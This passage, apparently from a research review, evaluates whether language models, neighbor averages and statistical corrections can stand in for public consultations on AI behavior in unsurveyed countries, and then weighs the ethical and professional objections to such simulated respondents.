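| Europe, Qwen with full profile | No | Yes, background details of 685 respondents | Country name |
| Europe, Qwen with name only | No | No | Country name |
| Europe, neighbor average | Yes, from the same region | No | Region |
| Europe, regression | Yes | No | Region, income per person |
| Climate, models in the main comparison | No | Yes, including the share personally willing to pay | Name, income, inequality, human development, temperature |
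| Climate, regressions | Yes, from 80% of the countries | Yes, the same | The same figures |
| Climate, models with name only | No | No | Country name |

The neighbor average had a large advantage because it used real answers to the same question. If people across southern Europe rate their trust in politicians at about 3 out of 10, the average of their answers will be about right for one more country there, while a model that sees no answers has to guess where on the scale answers usually fall. Wang acknowledges this but argues that the comparison is still the right one, since anyone validating a simulation across countries already has the other countries' data. Organizers who have consulted some countries and want to estimate the rest also have data from other countries. They could also put the neighbors' answers in the model's prompt, but Wang didn't test that.

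In the climate study, every method in the main comparison had the share of people willing to pay, a figure that would be missing for an unconsulted country. That share came from the same interviews as the answer to be estimated, so anyone able to ask Argentines whether they would pay could also have asked what they thought other Argentines would do. An AI consultation would be in a similar position if it knew how many Moroccans use chatbots against their own judgment of what is right, and had to estimate only Moroccans' guesses of that number.

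Wang's study comes closer to the real problem because neither the neighbor average nor the name-only prompt needs a survey in the target country. But it covers only countries whose neighbors had all answered the question, and it gives no level error for the name-only prompt. The climate study tests models given only the country's name, but it has no regression limited to facts available for any country, such as income and location. Most of those facts were weak predictors when people's own willingness was also in the regression, though they might predict better without it. So neither study settles which method is better for a country that has no survey, especially one whose neighbors haven't answered either.

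### Whether newer models would do better

Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the climate study's most recent model is from 2025. All six models are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models might reverse Wang's result, and three other studies from 2026 provide evidence on this.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) is the study closest to the topic of AI. It used a 2024 Eurobarometer survey on AI and work, covering the 27 EU countries, and gave four language models detailed profiles of over 10,000 real respondents. The table shows the between-country correlations for three groups of questions.

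| Model | Broad attitudes to AI | Effects of AI on working life | Specific uses of AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The last column matters most here because it includes questions about what an AI may do, namely whether it should monitor workers or dismiss them automatically. Two of the four models were nearly useless at ranking countries on these questions. All four also overstated public opposition, by between a quarter and two thirds of a point on a four-point scale. Better models clearly help, but the best correlations here are only moderately higher than the 0.55 for neighboring countries in Wang, which was measured on different questions.

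D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also trained conventional prediction programs on the real answers. These predicted individuals better than any language model did, but they can't serve as a country-level comparison because they add each country's real average back into their predictions. A good match with the national averages is therefore partly built in, and the team rightly left that comparison out. Nobody has yet reported how well an average of neighboring countries would do on the same AI questions.

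Using a larger model doesn't remove the advantage of real answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models, from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 WVS questions in 63 countries. One baseline was the most common answer among real people with the same demographic details. Every model, including the strongest, was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best baseline at predicting individuals' answers. But the baselines used answers to the same question from people in the target country, which an organizer wouldn't have.

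The newest models did well when they had real answers to start from. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group in that country, such as an age band, had answered. A statistical model estimated the same thing from how each group had differed from the national result in the past. On 400 randomly chosen results from recent opinion surveys, the Claude models missed by about 0.061 to 0.062 in total variation distance, about a tenth less than the statistical model's 0.068. Imam doesn't disclose the survey sources, so readers can't check the data, but he runs a company that sells a rival simulation model and has no obvious reason to exaggerate Claude's results. Many of the surveys were public before the Claude models came out, so some of their lead could come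 from remembering published results.

Imam's task is easier than estimating a country's answers, because the model is given the national figure. Still, the two studies suggest that a strong model helps when it has real answers to adjust, and helps much less when it must estimate the overall level itself. Wang's finding that most of the error is one constant per question is consistent with this. If this is right, the more useful test of a new model is whether it can improve on the neighbors' average when given that average in its prompt, rather than whether it can beat the average without seeing it.

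### Where neighbors are scarce

Neighbor averages also suit Europe unusually well, because nearly every country in Wang's survey has several similar countries that were asked the same questions in the same year, under the same sampling standards. But Israel formed a region by itself.

Elsewhere an organizer would have far less to work with. In the provisional WVS wave that asked about AI, an estimate for Kenya would have to average Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and South Africa, which are thousands of kilometers apart and differ in colonial history, language and income. A country in the former Soviet Union would have no consulted neighbor. In such places, a regression on income would be extrapolating, and the organizer might have to choose between a language model given only the country's name and an average of all the consulted countries.

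When no one has answered a new question yet, the nearest substitute may be an older question on a similar subject. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested this approach on 22 questions from a 2026 survey. One baseline copied the answers to the most similarly worded question from 2025, and another used the average of the 2025 questions from the same part of the survey. Neither ranked the new questions well by average answer, with rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.19, and GPT-4.1 did better than both. However, the most similar older question gave the best estimates of how much people disagreed. One of the 22 questions, about whether windows had been open in the past day, had also appeared in 2025. Each respondent simulated by GPT-4.1 repeated their own old answer to it, so the simulated average stayed at 0.36 while the real one rose to 0.62.

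### A fair test on questions about AI

A fair test would give a statistical method and a language model the same information about the same countries, and vary the amount. Three levels of information would cover most cases an organizer might face.

| What the organizer knows | Statistical method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Only public facts about the country, such as income and region, and no answers to the question from anywhere | None possible without answers | Country name and those facts in the prompt |
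| Also other countries' answers to the question | Overall average, neighbor average, regression on income | The same answers in the prompt |
| Also the country's older answers on values | Regression on cultural scores | The same older answers added to the prompt |

At the first level there is no other method to compare a model with, so the test would only show how large its errors are. The second level matters most for a consultation that has reached some countries and missed others. The test should include the overall average because a method that can't beat it adds no information about the particular country.

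Comparing these methods requires survey data good enough to tell them apart. Global Dialogues has the right kind of questions but too few people in each country. The Eurobarometer has large samples but covers only EU countries. The provisional WVS wave that Flanders and Nungsari used is the best source so far, with about 1,400 usable answers in each of 24 samples, although its respondents were asked to judge AI, not to say how an AI should behave. Anyone comparing the methods would also have to decide in advance how to treat people who had not heard of AI.

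A test on a single question couldn't separate Wang's 0.44 from 0.55, however large the samples are, because with 24 countries a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. The mean absolute error is more useful for deciding between methods, since researchers can compare the two methods' errors country by country. Results for ten or twenty questions on AI behavior would be better still, with the correlation calculated separately for each question.

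The test should hold out whole regions at a time and use only answers published after the models' training cutoff. The researchers should fix the prompt, the scale labels and the number of runs before they see any results. They should run each prompt at least twice to learn how much of a difference between methods is noise. The test should include countries like Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, where the values that correlate with a favorable view of AI elsewhere predicted almost nothing. A test limited to countries like those in Wang's survey would mostly show how well each method works where real surveys are easiest to run.

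## Correcting estimates with answers from real respondents

Answers from real respondents can improve a language model's estimate for a country, whether they come from that country or from others. Researchers have tested four ways of adding them, which differ greatly in what they require of organizers who have consulted nobody in the target country.

| Method | Needed from the target country | Needed from elsewhere |
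|---|---|---|
| Value personas | Individual answers to a values survey | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning on survey results | Nothing | Answer percentages for many questions |
| Rectification | A small random sample that answers the new question | Nothing |
| Predicting group differences | The national result for the new question | Past results broken down by group |

### Personas built from people's values

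Most simulations describe a person by facts such as age and education, which are only loosely related to opinions. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels and colleagues describe people by their values instead, using the ten WVS questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map.

To simulate Ghana, for example, the researchers draw real Ghanaian respondents from the WVS. Each respondent's persona consists of ten sentences starting with "You", one for each of their answers to the ten questions. A language model wrote these sentences in advance for every possible answer. The researchers give the model under test the persona and a new question, and record the probability it assigns to each answer option. They average these probabilities over many personas to get the national estimate.

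The sentences have to be worded carefully. A person who disapproves of homosexuality need not be conservative about everything, but a model will tend to answer as if they were. Sentences written to prevent this gave more accurate estimates than sentences that only stated the answer. Listing the respondent's raw survey answers in the prompt worked much worse than either.

The team tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4, on 35 other WVS questions in ten countries. Nine of these are at the outer edge of the cultural map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. The tenth is the United Kingdom, where ordinary prompts already did fairly well. For most combinations of model and country, value personas had a lower mean absolute error than prompts with a country label or a demographic persona. The gains were largest in countries that rarely appear in training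 text, such as Ghana, and they closed much of the gap between those countries and the United Kingdom.

Once the prompt contained a person's values, the country's name made only a modest difference, whereas demographic personas depended on it heavily. This suggests that the estimates come much more from what Ghanaians told interviewers than from what the model assumes about Ghana. But one measure, whether people put freedom and participation ahead of order and economic security, improved the estimates for Japan and Sweden and worsened those for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

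The test was also easier than a question about AI would be. The cultural map is based partly on religious belief, and several of the 35 test questions ask how important religion is to people or how often they attend services. No question behind the map is nearly as closely related to whether an AI should break a rule. Organizers could add a sentence about optimism toward science, which the WVS also measures and which is associated with favorable views of AI in most countries, but nobody has tested this.

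### Widening the spread without moving the average

Value personas still agree with one another more than real people do. Raising the temperature adds spread, but on an ordered scale it also pulls the average toward the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second term that pulls it back:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(β × r)

Here p is the probability the model gave to an answer, r is that answer's number on the scale, and T is the temperature. A numerical search finds the β that returns each persona's average to its original value, so the national average also stays the same.

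Suppose a model gives these probabilities for one persona on whether an AI system should break a rule to get a better result.

| Answer | Original | T = 2 only | T = 2 and average restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, definitely yes | 1.0% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| 2, probably yes | 9.0% | 17.8% | 14.7% |
| 3, probably no | 70.0% | 49.7% | 49.4% |
| 4, definitely no | 20.0% | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| Average | 3.09 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
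| Standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

With T = 2 alone, the average falls to 2.97. Setting β to about 0.19, which multiplies an answer's weight by 1.21 for each step up the scale, brings the average back to 3.09. The standard deviation is then 39% larger than it was originally.

The researchers set the temperature for each question using the other questions, where they knew how much real people disagreed. The spread of the simulated answers came much closer to that of the human ones.

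The method preserves the average answer, but the share of respondents choosing each option can change. In the example, calibration raises the share who would let the AI break the rule from 10% to 19%, which matters if an organizer publishes that share. The new figure may be more or less accurate, and the average can't be used to tell which. On a yes-or-no question, calibration changes nothing, because with two options the average determines both percentages. If a model has turned a 60/40 split into 97/3, calibration leaves it at 97/3.

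### Training a model on other countries' results

Fine-tuning is the only one of the four methods that needs nothing from the target country. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models to give the percentage of a country's people who choose each option. The training penalty for each question was

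Σ (real share) × ln(real share / model's share)

summed over the options. It is zero only when every percentage matches, so a model can't reduce it by putting everyone in the majority, as it can when training rewards it for matching individuals.

The training data covered 150 WVS questions in 46 countries. The team then tested the models on eight African countries, eleven middle-income countries and 61 questions about politics, all absent from the training data. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the last column, the team replaced the country's name in the prompt with another chosen at random.

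| Test | Before training | After training | After training, random country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Familiar questions, middle-income countries | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| New questions, middle-income countries | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

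Training helped in every test, but about four fifths of the average gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model therefore learned mostly how people in general answer survey questions. Naming the right country added about 0.055 on familiar questions and only 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones. If an organizer has already asked some countries an AI question, their answers can be included in the training data, and the first two rows apply. If nobody anywhere has answered the question, the last two rows apply, and the estimate would be little more than a guess at how people worldwide would answer.

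The model also learned something about the order of the options. Shuffling them lowered the score for familiar questions in African countries from 0.881 to 0.820, a bigger drop than naming the wrong country caused.

The training also improved Llama's predictions on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. Its score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten countries that had been in the training data, and from 0.613 to 0.755 in the middle-income countries. The model's most likely answer matched the public's most common one on 56% to 57% of questions, up from 45% to 47%.

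It is less clear whether fine-tuning beats a plain average of the consulted countries. Cao and colleagues included such an average, but it scored just 0.509 for African countries on familiar questions, which looks too low to be right. The fine-tuned model scored 0.826 when answering for a random country, and an average over 46 countries should come at least as close to Africa as the answers of one country picked at random. Until someone repeats the comparison, organizers should calculate the average themselves before they train a model.

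Answers from all the models, fine-tuned or not, varied less from country to country than real publics' answers do. A country with unusual views would still get an estimate too close to other countries'.

### Measuring a model's bias with a small sample

If organizers can interview even a hundred people in the target country, they can measure the model's error there and subtract it from the model's estimate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) calls this rectification. Organizers could use it, for example, to estimate how many Moroccans would let an AI system break a rule.

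The organizers first have the model answer as 10,000 personas that match the Moroccan population, and 27% say yes. They then ask 100 randomly chosen Moroccans the same question, and 41 say yes. The model also answers as each of those 100 people, using their age, education and other details, and gives 29 yeses. That is 12 points too low, so the organizers add 12 points to the 27% and get 39%.

In general,

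estimate = λ × (average simulated answer of the large group) + average over the sample of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the simulation counts. The example used λ = 1. With λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.2 × 27 + 41 − 0.2 × 29 = 40.6%, and with λ = 0 it is 41%, the result of the poll alone.

Simulated answers are cheap, so the large group can be as large as the organizers like, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample. The best λ is then the covariance of real and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones. With that choice, the variance of the estimate is

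(1 − r²) × variance of the real answers / n

where n is the sample size and r is the correlation, person by person, between what the model answered and what the person answered. At r = 0.35, 100 interviews are as informative as 114. At r = 0.7 they would be as informative as 196. So the benefit depends on how well a model predicts individuals, which is the task models are worst at. A model that gets the national percentage exactly right but assigns the answers to the wrong people adds nothing.

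Krsteski and colleagues tried this on three American survey questions, about calorie intake, living standards compared with one's parents, and the political neutrality of Supreme Court justices. They used 100 human answers, four small models and four ways of producing simulated answers. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. Correction with the best λ reduced the error to 3–5%.

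Most of that improvement came from the 100 people. The best λ averaged 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 on the three questions, so the simulation got little weight. The corrected estimates were as precise as polls of about 101 to 107 people on average, and 114 at best. When the team set λ to 1, trusting the model fully, the estimates were 32% to 43% less precise than the 100 interviews alone. Rectification with a well-chosen λ is safe, but in these results it added little to the interviews.

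A test outside the United States gave a similar result. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19 from 1 to 4, and treated 74 of them as the small sample. The real average rating of the false claims was 2.04. Rectification moved one simulation's estimate closer to that average, from 1.77 to 2.12. It moved a better simulation's estimate further away, from 2.02 to 2.11. After rectification, four different simulations all gave 2.11 or 2.12, presumably because the 74 people averaged about that.

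Organizers also can't use the same respondents for both fine-tuning and correction. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 74 respondents and then used those respondents to measure its bias, the model had largely memorized their answers, so its answers barely differed from theirs. One such model's estimate for the false claims was 1.57 before correction and 1.58 after. With 1,000 interviews available, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest bias by using 200 for fine-tuning and the other 800 for correction.

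A single national correction can make estimates worse for some groups. In the calorie data, it reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. Rectification also corrects the model toward whoever is in the sample, so if the 100 Moroccans are English-speaking members of an online panel, the result is an estimate for that group, not for Moroccans in general.

Even with only a handful of respondents in each country, organizers can correct the error that countries share. In the Eurobarometer test by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, for example, every model overstated opposition to AI at work. Twenty people per country would be far too few to correct each national estimate, but all 540 together would be enough to measure the shared error to within about 0.1 points. Organizers could then apply the same correction to a country where they asked nobody. Any error particular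 to that country would remain, and it may be large. In Wang's European study, the simulation's error was about four times as large in Bulgaria as in Finland.

### Predicting how groups differ from the national result

Imam's own model does the task he also gave Claude, predicting how a group, such as women over 65, differs from a known national result. If 40% of a country supports a policy, the model only has to predict whether support among older women is above or below 40%, and by how much. He trained it on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries. He keeps the sources and training details secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

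On the 400 group results that Imam gave to Claude, his model correctly predicted the direction of the group's difference from the national figure 84% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Opus 5, 81% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% for his statistical model. The lead over the Claude models is within the margin of error. The scoring also affects it, because the Claude models answered in whole percentages and often repeated the national figure exactly, which counted as half right. When they gave a different figure, they were right as often as Imam's model. Imam's model and the two Claude models were tied on the size of the differences.

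Imam's model lost its advantage on questions whose wording was new to it. Its error there was 0.047 in total variation distance, against 0.037 for Opus 5 and 0.033 for Opus 5.5. It also lost its advantage on surveys unlike those in its training data. On a study of attitudes to migration, its error was 0.051, while giving every group the national result had an error of 0.042. On surveys conducted after the release of the model he built on, which mostly repeated old questions, its error was 0.046, while adding each group's last known difference from the national result to the new national result had an error of 0.041. Questions about how an AI should behave would have new wording and no last known difference to add.

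To limit such failures, Imam adds a fallback rule. For each survey, a program uses questions with known group results to determine when the model's adjustments help. It then applies an adjustment only if a signal in the model's output passes a threshold, and otherwise returns the national result. In a test with an earlier version of the model, the rule kept 74% of the adjustments on opinion surveys and reduced the error from 0.078 to 0.068. On a transit company's passenger survey, where the adjustments would have raised the error from 0.051 to 0.062, it blocked 98% of them.

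This rule makes sense for any of the methods here, since an organizer needs some way to decide when an estimate is worse than a plain average. But setting the threshold requires known results for half a survey, and the method as a whole needs the national figure, which an unconsulted country lacks. The method is best suited to use after a poll of a few hundred people, which can give a decent national result but not a breakdown by age and region.

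The starting figure doesn't have to be a national result. Organizers could perhaps give the model the average of neighboring countries and ask how the target country differs from it, but Imam hasn't tested that. In his one trial with another kind of starting figure, the model forecast how riders would respond to a metro closure. It predicted that 12% would change their behavior when it was given a standard planning estimate of 9%, and 45% when it was given no estimate, so its forecast depended heavily on having a starting figure. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows which forecast is closer.

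### How many interviews an estimate is worth

Organizers can judge any of these estimates by how many randomly chosen people they would have to poll to do equally well. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the number of training examples that a conventional algorithm needs to predict as well as the language model.

The standard error of a percentage in a simple random poll is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share. The average size of the miss is about 0.8 times that. When p is 50%, this comes to

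average miss ≈ 0.4 / √n

A poll of 75 people has an average error of 4.6 points, the same as the best climate estimate by Powdthavee and Geiger. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given only a country's name, had an error of 7.6 points, the same as a poll of 28 people. These comparisons overstate the models' accuracy a little, because the climate question asked people to guess a percentage. If their guesses had a standard deviation of 25 points, a poll of 19 people would have matched the best estimate.

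That estimate used a median of 1,000 survey interviews per country, more than ten times as many as the equivalent poll.

The European results look worse still on this measure. Assuming answers have a standard deviation of a quarter of the scale, the average of neighboring countries was about as informative as 13 interviews, and the small language model with full personal profiles was as informative as one or two.

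Poll organizers can also calculate sampling error in advance. With a random sample of 75 people in any country, the result falls within about 11 points of the true share 95% of the time. The climate estimate's 4.6-point error is an average over countries where the answer was already known, so nobody can say how large the error will be for a country unlike those.

Combining an estimate with a poll can reduce the error. If each is off by 4.6 points on average, as a poll of 75 people would be, and their errors are unrelated, the midpoint between them is off by about 3.3 points, as good as a poll of 150. A good estimate is therefore worth having if the budget allows only 75 interviews. It adds almost nothing to a poll of 1,000, where it cuts the average error from 1.26 points to 1.22.

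Real polls in countries that are hard to survey need more than 75 people, because they can't draw names at random from a complete list. Interviewers usually choose some villages and neighborhoods and talk to several people in each, and neighbors tend to think alike. As with neighboring countries in a regression, each extra answer then adds less, and the number of interviews needed rises by a factor of

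1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the number of interviews in each place and c is how alike the answers of neighbors are, from 0 to 1. With ten interviews per place and c = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so it takes about 143 people to match 75 random ones. Weighting a lopsided sample costs even more. An average wave of Global Dialogues loses more than four fifths of its information this way, and at that rate matching 75 people would take about 430. Organizers who want separate results for men and women, or for cities and the countryside, need that many in each group.

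Extra interviews don't help with people the poll can't reach. Suppose 60% of a country's adults have phones, and 45% of adults with phones would let an AI break a rule, compared with 25% of those without. The true share is 37%, but a phone poll will come out at about 45% whether it reaches 500 people or 50,000. A hundred face-to-face interviews, ten in each of ten randomly chosen places, would miss the true share by about 5 points on average, even after allowing for neighbors who think alike.

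## What a proxy cannot supply

Suppose a model predicts that 37% of Moroccans would let an AI system break a rule to get a better result, and a careful national survey later finds the same figure. Estimates this accurate would answer some objections to skipping the survey, but not all of them.

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Collective Intelligence Project's research director), Bergman and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI. Thirteen were papers or technical reports, and three were commercial products. The stated benefits were speed or scale in 14 proposals, lower costs in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protecting people from harmful studies in six. Ten proposals were supportive with few reservations, and only one was critical overall.

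The team's practical objections include invented answers and poor coverage of minority views, and they accept that better models could fix these problems. Their other objections are about the purpose of participation, and greater accuracy wouldn't resolve them.

### A forecast is not a mandate

Agnew and his co-authors draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who described representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them." Her 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* distinguishes several meanings of the word. A representative can resemble the people they represent. People can also authorize a representative beforehand or hold one to account afterwards. Pitkin thought each of these captured only part of the idea.

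Even if a simulation of Moroccans is accurate, Moroccans didn't authorize it and can't hold it to account. They didn't choose the model or the people who wrote the prompt, and they can't replace either. Similarly, even a perfect record of predicting elections wouldn't give a forecaster the authority to appoint a parliament.

Defenders of estimates can reply that surveys don't confer authority either. Nobody elected the thousand or so people in a wave of Global Dialogues, and a Kenyan who wasn't surveyed hasn't authorized anything. If a developer uses the answers only as information, an equally accurate estimate is just as useful.

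This reply works for consultations that only inform, but it gets weaker as consultations gain the influence their organizers want. By 2027, the Collective Intelligence Project hopes that public input will feed into decisions about which AI models companies release and governments buy, and that democratic legitimacy will be a routine requirement. The public's answers would then help to justify those decisions, which an estimate of the answers can't do.

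Simulating respondents also takes away the chance of being asked that a random sample gives every Moroccan adult. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages American polls, refuses to include simulated ones, partly citing the political scientist Sidney Verba's idea that polls give everyone an equal chance to take part.

### What people do besides answer

People may change their minds during a consultation. Global Dialogues aims to collect the judgments that people reach after hearing about tradeoffs and disagreements. Suppose 60% of a country's people at first want chatbots to refuse all medical questions, but only 40% still do after hearing from nurses in districts without a doctor. Old survey data can at best predict the initial 60%.

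An organizer could also simulate the discussion, but the Collective Intelligence Project's proposed test for simulated publics covers only survey answers, so it can't show whether simulated people change their minds when real ones would. Many consultations involve no discussion, though. Moral Machine players, for example, simply chose whom to spare, so an estimate of their choices doesn't miss any effect of discussion.

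People also raise questions that nobody had listed. In India, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, which pays people across the country for small data tasks. Karya's workers produced and evaluated over 25,000 queries in 11 languages on subjects such as health, farming and the law. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the Collective Intelligence Project and local civil society groups tested chatbots on practical questions about civic life. Most models gave generic, irrelevant replies, often even when the prompt supplied local context.

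A language model can also list questions that Sri Lankan voters might ask, and the list would probably look sensible. It could save time at the start of a project, but only Sri Lankans can tell the organizers which questions matter and which are missing.

Taking part also gives people ways to object. Agnew and colleagues list the rights to withhold data, to opt out, to express discontent and to resist. They add that a model won't report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper, as a person might. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a leading professional body for pollsters, says in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) that people may refuse any question or withdraw altogether. If half the people in a region won't talk to interviewers who work for an American AI company, the company learns something important from those refusals. When a simulated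 Moroccan declines to answer, the cause is more likely the model's safety training than anything about Moroccans.

Real consultations often give people little chance to use these rights. Agnew and colleagues themselves cite critics who complain that many "participatory" projects involve people without giving them any say. Someone paid to fill in a 15-minute questionnaire can do little except answer or quit. Replacing that questionnaire with an estimate therefore takes less away from people than replacing a meeting where they could have rewritten the agenda.

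Their last objection is about what an answer means. They imagine an alien who wanders into a laboratory at night and nudges a computer mouse, which records a 2 on a seven-point scale. The researcher has no reason to treat the 2 as a preference, because researchers interpret answers by assuming that they could trade places with the person who gave them. An organizer who only needs a percentage can reply that a model's output doesn't have to mean anything if it matches surveys, but an unconsulted country has no survey of the question to match it against.

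The people whose old answers go into an estimate also have an interest in how those answers are used. Value personas for Ghana, for example, reuse answers that Ghanaians gave WVS interviewers. The Insights Association, a market research trade body, warns in its *Code in Action* that participants may not expect their answers to feed simulated respondents. It advises researchers to explain such uses plainly and to consider whether the data is suitable if participants' consent doesn't clearly cover modeling. Removing names protects a Ghanaian respondent's privacy, but it doesn't settle whether she agreed to have her answers represent her country's views on AI.

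### Where the savings and the errors fall

Simulations tend to make larger errors in poorer and less connected countries, whose people are also the least likely to have been consulted. Better models may narrow this gap. In the AAPOR task force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) suspect that simulated responses are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach. Online panels are already fairly cheap, so replacing them saves little. Replacing interviewers who travel to remote villages saves far more, but an organizer has the least reason to trust the model there.

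Funders could easily give more weight to the savings than to the errors. A map with 20 countries filled in and the rest blank shows that more interviews are needed. Once estimates fill the blanks, a request to interview people in Niger looks like a request to check a number that already exists. Rothschild and colleagues warn that easier access to simulated responses could encourage researchers to rely on them too much.

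The evidence that this happens is indirect, but one American case is suggestive. According to 50+1, Axios reported in March 2026 that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem. The figure came from a "survey" that the organization Heartland Forward had commissioned from Aaru, a company that simulated the respondents. Heartland Forward bought the simulation even though Americans are among the easiest people in the world to poll.

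In many countries, though, nobody was going to pay for a survey, so an estimate can't displace one, and the alternative is no information at all. Publishing an estimate with a wide interval can help make the case for interviews. Organizers could also commit to replacing each estimate with interviews by a set date or withdrawing it.

### Estimates that feed later estimates

50+1 also raises the risk of a loop. If simulations learn from polls that include simulated answers, real opinion gradually drops out. An AI developer could create the same loop in its own products by simulating what Moroccans want, training its next chatbot to behave that way, and later asking that chatbot what Moroccans want. Agnew and colleagues count Constitutional AI, a well-known training method, among the substitution proposals they review. In this method, an AI system's judgments replace some of the human feedback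 used to make a chatbot less harmful.

A simple invented model shows how the error could build up. Let each round of estimation add a new error of 3 points in the same direction, and let a fraction w of what the next model learns about Moroccans come from the previous estimate, with the rest from real interviews. The error then follows

next error = w × current error + 3

and settles at 3 / (1 − w). If the model learns only from interviews, w is 0 and the error stays at 3 points. If 80% comes from earlier estimates, the error passes 10 points in the fifth round and approaches 15. By then successive estimates differ by only about one point, which an organizer could mistake for a sign that they are reliable. With no interviews, the error grows by 3 points every round.

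Nobody has measured such a feedback loop in a consultation on AI, and new errors might partly cancel each other out. Developers can also interrupt the loop by labeling simulated results and keeping them out of training data. Surveys of real chatbot users also measure opinions that chatbots have already influenced. In Global Dialogues, 47% of participants reported that talking to chatbots makes them more certain of their beliefs.

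Shared errors are a problem even without a loop. Averaging several polls reduces error because different pollsters make partly different mistakes. If three organizations simulate Moroccan respondents with similar models trained on similar text, agreement among their results is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate polls would be.

### Leaving a country out is also an estimate

The best argument for imputation is that a developer can't avoid making assumptions about an unconsulted country. A chatbot available in Morocco has to respond somehow when a Moroccan asks it to help break a rule. A developer that follows the average of the consulted countries assumes that Moroccans agree with that average, and one that follows its own judgment assumes that they agree with its staff. Neither assumption comes with an uncertainty interval or a test, and the developer may not notice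 that it has made one.

Worldwide figures have the same problem. Suppose a consultation covers countries with 60% of the world's adults and finds that 30% of adults there would let an AI break the rule. Reporting this as "30% of the world" assumes that 30% of the remaining adults would too. If half of them would, the true figure is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%.

The organizer could instead publish the full range of possibilities. The world figure is 18% if nobody in the missing countries would allow it and 58% if everybody there would. That range requires no guess about the missing countries, but it is very wide. Estimating that between 20% and 60% of people there would allow it narrows the range to between 26% and 42%. Even a rough estimate is useful here, and the organizer has stated its assumption openly.

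One limit of the argument is that it only justifies an estimate that is more accurate than the assumption it replaces, and some estimates aren't. In the climate study by Powdthavee and Geiger, the best model given only a country's name was probably no more accurate than the average of the other countries.

The other limit is that an estimate can hide the fact that people were not consulted. Without one, they can see that they were left out and complain about it. With one, a developer may start to claim public support that it would never have claimed otherwise. So the argument supports using estimates to make decisions that someone has to make anyway, but it gives no reason to present them as the public's voice.

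The ICC/Esomar code (2025), published by the International Chamber of Commerce and the worldwide research association Esomar, requires market and opinion researchers to be open about gaps in their data or in its coverage of the population. A consultation that presents 60% of the world's adults as the whole world breaks the spirit of that rule, whether or not it uses a model.

### What pollsters and their professional bodies require

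AAPOR's members amended their code in June 2026 to deal with simulated respondents. The new definitions count only human beings as participants, which excludes "silicon responses," "digital twins" and "synthetic responses." Researchers may not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created through AI. If they mix simulated cases with real ones, they must say clearly that not all of the data came from people. They must also report the number of human responses, how they generated the simulated ones, and whether anyone validated the output.

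The task force that proposed the changes recommends against reporting the number of simulated respondents. That number depends on technical choices, such as how often a program repeats a request, and a large number can make a result look more precise than it is.

These rules fit language models better than they fit cultural proxies. A regression on individualism scores isn't obviously "created through artificial intelligence," so an organizer might argue that the ban on calling it a survey doesn't apply. But the code requires researchers to discuss any imputation, and a regression presented as a poll would mislead readers just as much.

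The ICC/Esomar code, updated in July 2025, requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or synthetic personas, and how much human oversight there was. When they publish findings, they must disclose whether such methods played a significant role. The code does not ban particular words. Both codes bind mainly members of research associations, and an AI company that publishes its own estimates may employ none.

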